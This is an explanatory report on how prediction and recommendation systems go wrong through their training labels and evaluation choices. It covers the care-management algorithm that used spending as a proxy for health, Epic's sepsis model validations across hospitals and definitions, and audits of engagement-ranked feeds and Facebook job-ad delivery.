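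The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers counted each patient's active chronic conditions and compared patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse body measurements than white patients with the same scores, and these measurements depend less on how thoroughly a doctor records diagnoses. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier medical studies associate differences of that size with 7.6 and 30 percent higher mortality, respectively.

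The product nevertheless predicted spending well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found almost nothing wrong.

The bias arose because spending depended on access to care as well as illness, as in the example where spending equals access times need. Black patients in the sample had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12 percent more. Among people with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Their costs were also lower for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if care often reached them late.

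Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also reduce the care Black patients get. They cite a randomized trial in which Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. Their own data don't show how much each cause contributes.

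### What changing the target achieved

Of the patients who scored above the 97th percentile, 17.7 percent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would be 46.5 percent if equally sick patients received the same score. They simulated this by repeatedly swapping a white patient just above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick.

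The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the product was meant to predict, which no hospital could know in advance, so the 46.5 percent is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a better model would do. The researchers also trained three new models, which give a more practical estimate. These models used the same kinds of input, left out race, and differed only in their labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

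| Label used in training | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The patients selected this way accounted for about a quarter less of total spending but almost as much avoidable spending. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management mainly prevents emergencies and raises spending on primary care. Even a hospital interested only in savings would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable spending rather than total spending, which would also have given more places to Black patients.

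Doctors who reviewed the high-scoring patients did little to correct the bias. Of those who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9 percent. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so these figures do not measure the doctors' judgment alone.

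When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the spending label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, in a test on past records. In 2019 the two groups were still working on a version for release, so the paper could not report any change in who received care.

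A health label has weaknesses too, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Health systems also assume that the sickest patients gain most from the programme. If moderately ill people gain more from a nurse's help, ranking by illness would also choose the wrong patients, whatever their race.

### A sepsis warning trained on bills

About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. More than half of American hospitals use records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that repeatedly scores every patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

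In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a cut-off of 6 points, the model flagged a third of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of hospitalizations, so in every 1,000 the model would flag about 23 of 70 cases and miss the other 47. It would also flag about 170 patients without sepsis.

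Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each analysis defined a case of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article by the university's health policy institute, IHPI. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. But hospitals and departments bill differently, and clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients. MedCity News (2021) quoted a blunter criticism, that the model had learned to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis".

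The timing matters because the first version used antibiotics as an input. A patient already receiving them scores higher, but by then the doctor suspects an infection and gains little from the warning.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies that fit this explanation. Cull and colleagues defined sepsis by diagnostic codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83, as high as Epic's best figure. Kamran and colleagues used clinical criteria and measured 0.62. Their result fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they counted only scores from before treatment began. The two studies also covered different patients, so the definition may not account for the whole difference.

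Epic objected that the Michigan study "did not take into account the analysis and required fine tuning" that precede real use. It also cited researchers at the University of Colorado's health system, who had found the model more accurate than the warning score they were using, MedCity News reported. The tuning objection has some force against the figures for missed cases and false alarms, because a hospital can reduce one by moving the cut-off, though the other then rises. It has little force against the AUROC, which summarizes performance at every cut-off. Hospitals could not adjust the first version's internal weights. The Colorado result may well be right too, since a mediocre model can still be more accurate than the score it was compared with.

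A later comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, helped explain why results differed so much. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Very sick patients often have abnormal test results whether or not they are septic, which makes sepsis harder to detect. The researchers suggested that the model might be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill.

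COVID-19 also changed what the scores meant. IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts rose even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan described the number of alerts as untenable.

In a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of those studies had tested its first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients.

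### Four hospitals and four cut-offs

Epic released that second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can refit it to its own patient records. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

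*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model before switching it on. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off at which the model would detect 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
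|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False positive rate at that cut-off | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new model performed better than the old one at every site. The comparison is fair because the old model kept running silently on the same patients, where its AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model also depended less on clinicians noticing sepsis first. When the researchers counted only scores from before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis), its AUROC fell by at most 0.03.

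Because the cut-offs range from 14 to 37, the same raw score means different things at different hospitals. A score that peaks at 30 would be more than twice the alert level at Michigan and just high enough for an alert at Oregon, but it would not trigger one at Emory or MetroHealth. A doctor who moved from Emory to Michigan and still found a score of 30 reassuring would overlook patients whom Michigan's cut-off would flag.

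Because the scale runs from 0 to 100, people may also read the score as a percentage. Dutta and colleagues, who tested a locally trained copy at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. In their test, no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any cut-off, however high.

Refitting the model at each hospital doesn't solve this problem, because the scores still aren't on a common scale. Epic suggests a cut-off of 25 for initial evaluation. That would catch fewer than 60 percent of cases at Michigan, and more than 60 percent at the other three systems but with extra false alarms. A single cut-off may not suit even one health system. At Mass General Brigham, the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients but 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

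MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the lowest false positive rate, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The AUROCs partly reflect the mix of patients. The Michigan and Oregon data came only from large referral hospitals, where people stay longer and often develop sepsis after they arrive. Many patients at Emory and MetroHealth went home within hours, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one system, with an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. MetroHealth's 0.92 therefore doesn't show that a very ill patient would get a better warning there than at Michigan.

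The table also leaves out some of the patients who were sickest on arrival. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30.1 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8 percent at Emory. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42 percent of all cases at Michigan and 54 percent at Emory. No model could have given these patients much warning, but the share excluded depends partly on how quickly a hospital draws and analyses blood.

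### Three definitions of the same disease

Dutta and colleagues ran the model on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. They then checked the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV at a balanced cut-off | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; training this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
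| SEP-1 | Medicare quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved AUROC by 0.09 within one health system, almost as much as the difference of 0.10 between Wong's four systems under one definition. A hospital could truthfully quote any of these figures. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, a definition it was not trained on, probably because SEP-1 requires clearly abnormal signs, such as fever or a fast heart rate, that the model also uses as inputs. But fewer patients met SEP-1 than Sepsis-3, so a smaller share of alerts was correct under SEP-1.

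Clinicians' decisions also shape the Sepsis-3 label, because it counts a patient only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If staff overlook a septic patient whom the model has flagged, the records show a false alarm. The opposite error is possible where staff can see the alerts, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that help make the patient a recorded case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new model. That is only partly reassuring, because the old model's alerts had already been prompting staff at all four sites.

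### The best score of a stay, or every score

The figures above mostly use one score per patient, the highest before sepsis began or the patient went home, but nurses and doctors receive a stream of alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model both ways, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per patient, AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. When the researchers tested the scores hour by hour, AUROC was 0.62 and only 4 percent of alerts were followed by sepsis within eight hours, which means 24 false alerts for every true one.

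The usual evaluation method overstates the model's performance in two ways. In their version of it, Tuttle and colleagues used each septic patient's highest score from the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay didn't count. For all other patients they used the highest score from the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

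Researchers disagree about one common remedy for too many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and calculated that doing so for eight hours would greatly reduce the total number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same eight-hour silence cut the hourly AUROC to 0.53, close to chance. They think an early false alarm can silence a later, correct alert.

Other hourly results are better. Wong and colleagues measured 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both used tuned models, which may explain part of the difference, but the methods also differed. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so a model could not score higher simply because most sepsis appears soon after arrival.

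With one score per patient, the untuned model's 0.86 is within the range of the four tuned systems. Wong and colleagues couldn't measure what tuning added, because all their sites had tuned the model. The second version is clearly better than the first, but these studies don't show how much of the improvement comes from tuning it to each hospital.

### Why Duke's model travelled well

Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University in North Carolina and used there since 2018, kept its accuracy at other hospitals without refitting. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments in Ohio. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 in earlier tests on Duke's own patients.

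The alerts' performance varied more between departments than those figures show. *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, the study's preprint, also reports that if each department set its cut-off so that one alert in five was correct, the model would catch 76 percent of cases at the largest department but only 27 percent at Green, a standalone site. Green had the highest AUROC of the four, but only 1 percent of its patients had sepsis, compared with nearly 4 percent at the largest department.

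The Duke model differs most clearly from Epic's first version in how sepsis was defined. Duke's researchers defined it by vital signs, laboratory results and an order for a blood culture, and they applied the same rules in Ohio. These criteria are less likely than billing habits to vary between hospitals. The Duke model also tracks how a patient's measurements change, which may help it recognize sepsis early.

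The test in Ohio was easier in some respects, too. It covered only the first 36 hours of visits that began in emergency departments, whereas the Michigan study covered whole hospital stays. Duke's definition resembles SEP-1, under which Epic's second version reached 0.94 at Mass General Brigham. The Ohio team also worked from past records, so it did not have to deal with staff reacting to alerts. Sepsis Watch may be the better model, but Valan and colleagues did not run Epic's on the same patients, which they list as a limitation. Their results show that a model can keep its ranking ability in new hospitals without local tuning, though Green would still have needed local validation to find a workable cut-off.

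### Gaps between races and gaps between hospitals

The sepsis studies did not find the kind of racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues reported. In their fairness audit, Wong and colleagues compared AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and each group's AUROC was close to what its sepsis rate would predict. At Mass General Brigham, AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients, who had less sepsis, and 0.88 for white patients. In Ohio, the Duke model ranked risk among Black patients about as accurately as among white patients at the largest department and somewhat more accurately at the other three, although one of those had only 279 visits by Black patients.

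Error rates were less even. At a cut-off of 25, the model's false positive rate was 15.3 percent for white patients and 6.0 percent for Black patients by Tuttle and colleagues' figures, so it did not satisfy equalized odds. It caught 63 percent of cases among white patients and 60 percent among Black patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance because only 77 cases were among Black patients. The gap by age was much larger, with the model catching 67 percent of cases among patients over 69 and 35 percent among those under 34.

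These audits can miss bias because their labels depend on a clinician having suspected an infection. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the missed cases are not recorded as sepsis, and the model looks equally good for everyone. The care-management algorithm also looked fair until researchers compared its scores with patients' health instead of their medical costs. A similar check for sepsis would have physicians review the charts of a random sample of patients, including those who were not treated for it.

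A model that performs unevenly across hospitals can create a racial disparity if Black and white patients go to different hospitals. In Wong and colleagues' data, Black patients accounted for 66 percent of encounters at Emory and 43 percent at MetroHealth, where AUROC was highest, compared with 15 percent at Michigan and 5 percent at Oregon. The differences in this small set of hospitals did not disadvantage Black patients, but they could elsewhere.

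Refitting the care-management algorithm to local data would not have fixed it, because it would still have predicted spending. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a spending model on the hospital's own data, 14.1 percent of the patients it ranked highest were Black, compared with 17.7 percent for the national product, though they tested their model on a smaller sample. Validating the algorithm locally against spending alone would also have missed the problem.

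Evidence about whether patients benefit is much thinner than evidence about accuracy. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44 percent after one hospital introduced alerts from Epic's first version. Dutta and colleagues consider that result open to serious bias. Cull's study identified sepsis by billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will diagnose more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if no more patients survive. Wong and colleagues did not design their study of the second version to measure deaths.

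## Audits and experiments on feeds, friend suggestions and advertising

Engineers train recommenders on users' behavior because they have no direct record of what users want. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The ranking treats each of these as a sign that the user wants more of the same, although people also linger on arguments they regret opening.

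Researchers can test this assumption by asking users what they wanted to see and comparing the answers with what the system showed them. Advertising needs a different test, because a woman who never sees a job advert leaves no record of wanting the job. Auditors buy adverts, choose a broad target audience and check who the platform shows them to.

### Choosing films against the clock

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) argues that recommenders can learn more prejudice than their users would endorse. Psychologists have found that people favour their own group more when they choose quickly than when they stop to think, and much online behaviour is quick. A model trained on quick clicks would then treat automatic reactions as considered preferences. Slow choices can be prejudiced too, so the paper predicts only that a model trained on faster behaviour will be more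 biased than one trained on slower behaviour.

To test it, the researchers asked people to pick four films from a list of 42. The films appeared three at a time, each with the name of a person who supposedly recommended it. Each name suggested a race and gender, and the researchers assigned the names to films at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for some names over others. They gave one group five minutes, warned them that this was not much time, and showed a clock counting down in milliseconds. The other group had 15 minutes and a clock that counted in minutes.

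In the first experiment, with 981 participants, people in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender shared their race or gender. For people with plenty of time, the difference was 1.4 points. Participants chose about 18 percent of the films that out-group members recommended. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found differences of 0.5 points for those in a hurry and 0.8 points for those with plenty of time. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and the larger one was in the group with plenty of time, contrary to the prediction.

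Agan and colleagues then trained a separate ranking model on each group's choices and tested both models on the same held-out participants. In the first experiment, the model trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, while the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher. In the second, the gaps were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the men's choices had shown no clear bias.

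A ranking can magnify a small difference between groups because the model's predictions leave out much of the variation in click rates. Suppose own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average. Within each group, features available to the model, such as topic, cause click rates to vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and features unavailable to it add independent variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. A random own-group post then has a higher true click rate than a random out-group post about 56 percent of the time, but the model ranks it higher 76 percent of the time.

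The same process turns a chance pattern in the training data into a consistent gap in the rankings. The 3.3-place gap shows how a platform's model could treat out-group posts after learning from similar data, whether the pattern was real or accidental. It therefore doesn't show that the men in the second experiment were prejudiced.

In a third experiment, new participants chose from films in either a random order or an order set by a model trained on rushed choices. They favoured own-group recommendations in both cases, but considerably more with the model's order. Agan and colleagues describe a "double penalty" for out-group posts. The model ranks them lower, so people reading from the top are less likely to see them, and users then pass over the ones they do see.

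The laboratory evidence that hurry itself matters is still thin. A 2025 trial registration, also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes plans for two larger experiments with 1,600 white men in each. The rushed group would get five minutes in one experiment and one minute in the other, because the researchers did not know how much pressure it takes to make people choose automatically. They calculated that each experiment could reliably detect a 2.1 percentage point effect from hurry. The first experiment, in 2023, had found an effect of 1.7 points with far fewer people. The registration, last updated in July 2025, lists no results.

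### News Feed and People You May Know

Two of Facebook's recommenders allowed a test outside the laboratory, because one relies mostly on quick behaviour and the other on slower decisions. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll past in moments, while People You May Know suggests new friends, and people think longer before sending a request. Agan and colleagues surveyed 300 users, who reported more deliberation about friend suggestions than about News Feed posts on all nine measures.

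For the audit, 662 American users shared their screens over Zoom. Research assistants noted the position of each of the first 60 posts in a user's feed and the apparent race of the person who posted it. Users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post. The researchers could then compare posts that a user wanted equally but that came from friends of different races.

News Feed ranked own-group posts 1.19 places higher than out-group posts that users wanted equally. Own-group posts in the bottom quarter of users' ratings ranked above out-group posts in the next quarter up. Users' ratings showed that they wanted own-group and out-group posts about equally. The researchers detected no difference in People You May Know, which they checked for 436 of the users, and the data rule out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

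The pattern was similar among 200 users in India, where the researchers grouped people by religion, Hindu or Muslim. News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. The gap in friend suggestions was about 0.2 places, but with so few users the true figure could be as high as 0.84.

An average penalty of one place in 60 is small for any single post, but it may matter more at the top of the feed, where people spend most of their attention. Users' own group accounted for 44.7 percent of the ten posts they most wanted to see and 50.5 percent of the first ten posts Facebook showed them. In a subset of 104 users, 59.9 percent of the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on came from the user's own group.

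The audit supports the claim that News Feed departs from users' stated wishes more strongly than the claim that quick behaviour is the reason. News Feed and the friend recommender differ in many other ways, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, and Facebook keeps its formulas secret. The researchers also asked users different questions about each. For friend suggestions, users rated how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend. The results held when the researchers excluded posts from family, but Facebook may also favour close friends, who often share a user's background.

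### Twitter's ranking and the newest posts

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed of the newest tweets from accounts the user follows. They needed this comparison because a user may see angry tweets just from following angry people. For two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that each system would have shown to 806 American users. A browser extension copied the engagement feed from each user's homepage, and the researchers requested the chronological tweets from Twitter's data service. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which system had picked them. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose the most striking outcomes afterwards.

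The table shows how much higher or lower the engagement feed scored than the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, or typical spread, of each measure in the chronological feed.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
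| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, but its political tweets were much angrier and users wanted them less. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because content people enjoy should bring them back. Readers instead reported more of every emotion measured, including happiness. When GPT-4 replaced the readers as judge of the tweets, the results for partisanship, hostility and authors' emotions were in the same direction.

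The comparison probably leaves out some of the algorithm's influence, because the algorithm also affects the chronological feed. People often follow accounts that it has shown them, and writers may learn to post what it rewards. The survey's participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey. The survey measured reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed people's feeds for between two weeks and three months and found no significant effect on their hostility towards the other party.

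### Ranking by stated preference

A platform could rank posts by what users say they want instead of by engagement. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets each user rated. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets became the new feed, with ties broken at random.

Tweets in this feed were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. The feed showed fewer attacks on the user's own side but about as many on the other side.

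Politics therefore seems to differ from race and religion, where the Facebook audit found that users' stated wishes favoured their own group less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate, so asking them to reflect does not remove it.

When two tweets had equal scores in the simulation, the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more of their own side. But it also means the platform, not just the user, decides what belongs in the feed. The simulation had only about 20 tweets to rank, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would be happy to read.

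Another study found that ranking by stated values does not necessarily produce a one-sided feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources, but while scrolling they had not engaged with them any more than with unreliable ones.

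Twenty participants arranged up to 15 posts into a feed for one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The feeds they made put trustworthy sources near the top and resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did. They kept about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking.

The difference from the Twitter result may come from the task. Milli's participants said what they wanted to see themselves, whereas Kim's designed a feed for someone else, which invites people to think about what is good for a reader. Kim's team had also deliberately filled the set of posts with opposing views.

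Kim's study can't show how common the gap between behaviour and stated values is. Of the 38 people who had passed the earlier checks, 34 (about nine in ten) showed a gap, and the researchers excluded the other four. But the test made a gap easy to find. It recorded one for anyone who engaged with low-quality news after giving that kind of post no more than one coin, when an even split would have given each post only 1.25. The time limit and the instruction to react instinctively would also have encouraged engagement that people did not endorse.

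Platforms can't ask users about every post. In one of two alternatives proposed by Agan and colleagues, a platform could survey a small sample of users to learn which kinds of post people click on more than they want to, then adjust the ranking of those kinds for everyone. The platform wouldn't need to know anyone's race or religion to do this.

The other method compares two behaviours, one more automatic than the other. Suppose own-group posts lead by 6 percentage points in clicks and 4 points in comments, and separate research suggests that reflexive bias is three times as large in clicks as in comments. The 2-point difference is then two thirds of the bias in clicks, so that bias is 3 points and the remaining 3 points are considered preference. The result depends heavily on the ratio. If the bias were only twice as large in clicks, the considered preference would be 2 points.

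### Reflection inside the feed

Users rarely return to a settings page to tell a platform what they want, so a system that depends on stated preferences needs an easier way to collect them. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension that collects preferences while people watch YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. A user might ask for more science facts and fewer video games. When it is unclear whether a video fits a preference, the extension prompts the user and refines its description of that preference. It also suggests new preferences, for example when someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one.

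Compass changes a user's YouTube feed by simulating viewing behaviour to steer the algorithm and by adding or removing videos directly on the user's screen. In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass, and seven used a version that required them to write their preferences on a separate page and press a button to reapply them.

Videos that matched something the user had asked to see made up 49 percent of the Compass feeds and 20 percent of the others. Compass users spent 59 percent of their viewing time on such videos, compared with 21 percent for the other group. Compass users refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the other group made one refinement in total, and one person in that group forgot that the system existed.

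Compass did not significantly reduce the videos people wanted to avoid. Its users reported more control over their feeds but did not rate their time as significantly better spent. The researchers recruited a tiny sample through personal connections. Some of the extra matches may also reflect broader preferences, since a user who widens "science facts" to include history will find more videos that fit. Compass users' feeds started out well matched and stayed that way, while the other group's feeds started lower and improved faster but did not catch up.

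### Bedtime reminders that kept people watching

A large experiment in China shows how a recommender can undo an attempt to help its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, the platform enlisted 28 celebrities to record friendly messages telling people to go to sleep. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one.

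The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent in the group eligible for the boost, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. About 18 percent of the eligible group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the others, so the effect on those who saw one must have been much larger. Late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later, long after the boost had ended.

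Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the algorithm data it had lacked. It had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence that they liked them. When these users watched the reminders, it began to recommend more entertainment, including games, anime and sport, and less news and reading. The researchers describe this as meeting "latent demand" and improving the match between users and videos.

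But the evidence for a better match is that people watched more, and whether watching more indicates a better match is what's in dispute. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of inconsistent preferences, sessions can get longer either because a feed has become more valuable or because it has become harder to put down. The analysis relied on usage records, which can't distinguish between the two here. The platform had started the campaign because it considered late-night viewing unhealthy, and by that standard the change made things worse.

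### The case for trusting behaviour

An economist might reply that the surveys are at fault, because people answer them with what they would like others to think they want. Saying that you want serious news takes no effort, while watching a video takes time you could spend on something else. On this view, behaviour shows what people want.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Milli's participants also rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall, and in the Facebook audit the posts that users wanted more tended to rank higher. So behaviour is some evidence of what people want, and a platform that ignored it would lose much of what makes a feed useful. Surveys also have faults. For example, tired participants stop thinking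 about their answers.

Agan and colleagues checked whether participants had hidden racial preferences in their answers. They asked 50 participants what the study was about, and none mentioned race. To hide a preference for their own group, users would also have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts. The researchers add that dishonest answers should have distorted the friend-suggestion results too, but this argument is weaker because it isn't embarrassing to admit that you don't recognize a stranger.

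A person's behaviour can suggest conflicting wishes, which is a harder problem for the objection. Someone may watch a quarrel to the end, decline to comment on it and later mute the account that posted it. A platform has to decide which of these acts to count, and the data don't determine the answer. Twitter's users returned to a feed whose political tweets they said they didn't want. They may have done so out of bad habit, or because the feed was good enough in other ways to make the politics tolerable.

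Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, argue that simply respecting people's choices does little to correct their mistakes, while nudging everyone towards the same behaviour ignores real differences in taste. They propose algorithms that help each person work out what they would want on reflection. Compass is a small attempt at this.

The Facebook and Twitter audits show that people's behaviour and their survey answers differ, most clearly about political posts, but not that the survey is right whenever they differ. A fairer comparison would use a third measure, which neither audit had, such as whether people were glad a week later that they had seen a post.

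### Who sees a job advert

When an advertising system misjudges people, they can miss an opportunity without ever learning about it. An employer can ask Facebook to show a job advert to adults of every race and gender in a state, but the platform still chooses which of them see it. Each time a space opens in someone's feed, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that person. The winner depends on how much each advertiser will pay and how relevant the platform predicts the advert will be, which often means how likely the person is to click.

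Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to see who Facebook would show them to. They targeted adverts for different jobs at the same audience and asked Facebook to maximize clicks. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the adverts were 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs at taxi companies. Some housing adverts reached an audience that was over 72 percent Black, while others reached one that was about 51 percent Black.

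Facebook reports the age, gender and region of the people who see an advert, but not their race. Auditors therefore use public voter records to build an audience in which, for instance, all the Black voters live in one set of regions and all the white voters in another, so that they can infer race from region. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes how auditors repeat each test with the regions swapped, so that they don't mistake a regional difference, such as a local liking for country music, for a racial one.

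Lumber and cashier jobs may attract people with different qualifications, which could explain some of the skew. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for this in a 2021 audit of job adverts on Facebook and LinkedIn by comparing jobs that required similar qualifications. They found a gender skew on Facebook that qualifications could not explain, but none on LinkedIn.

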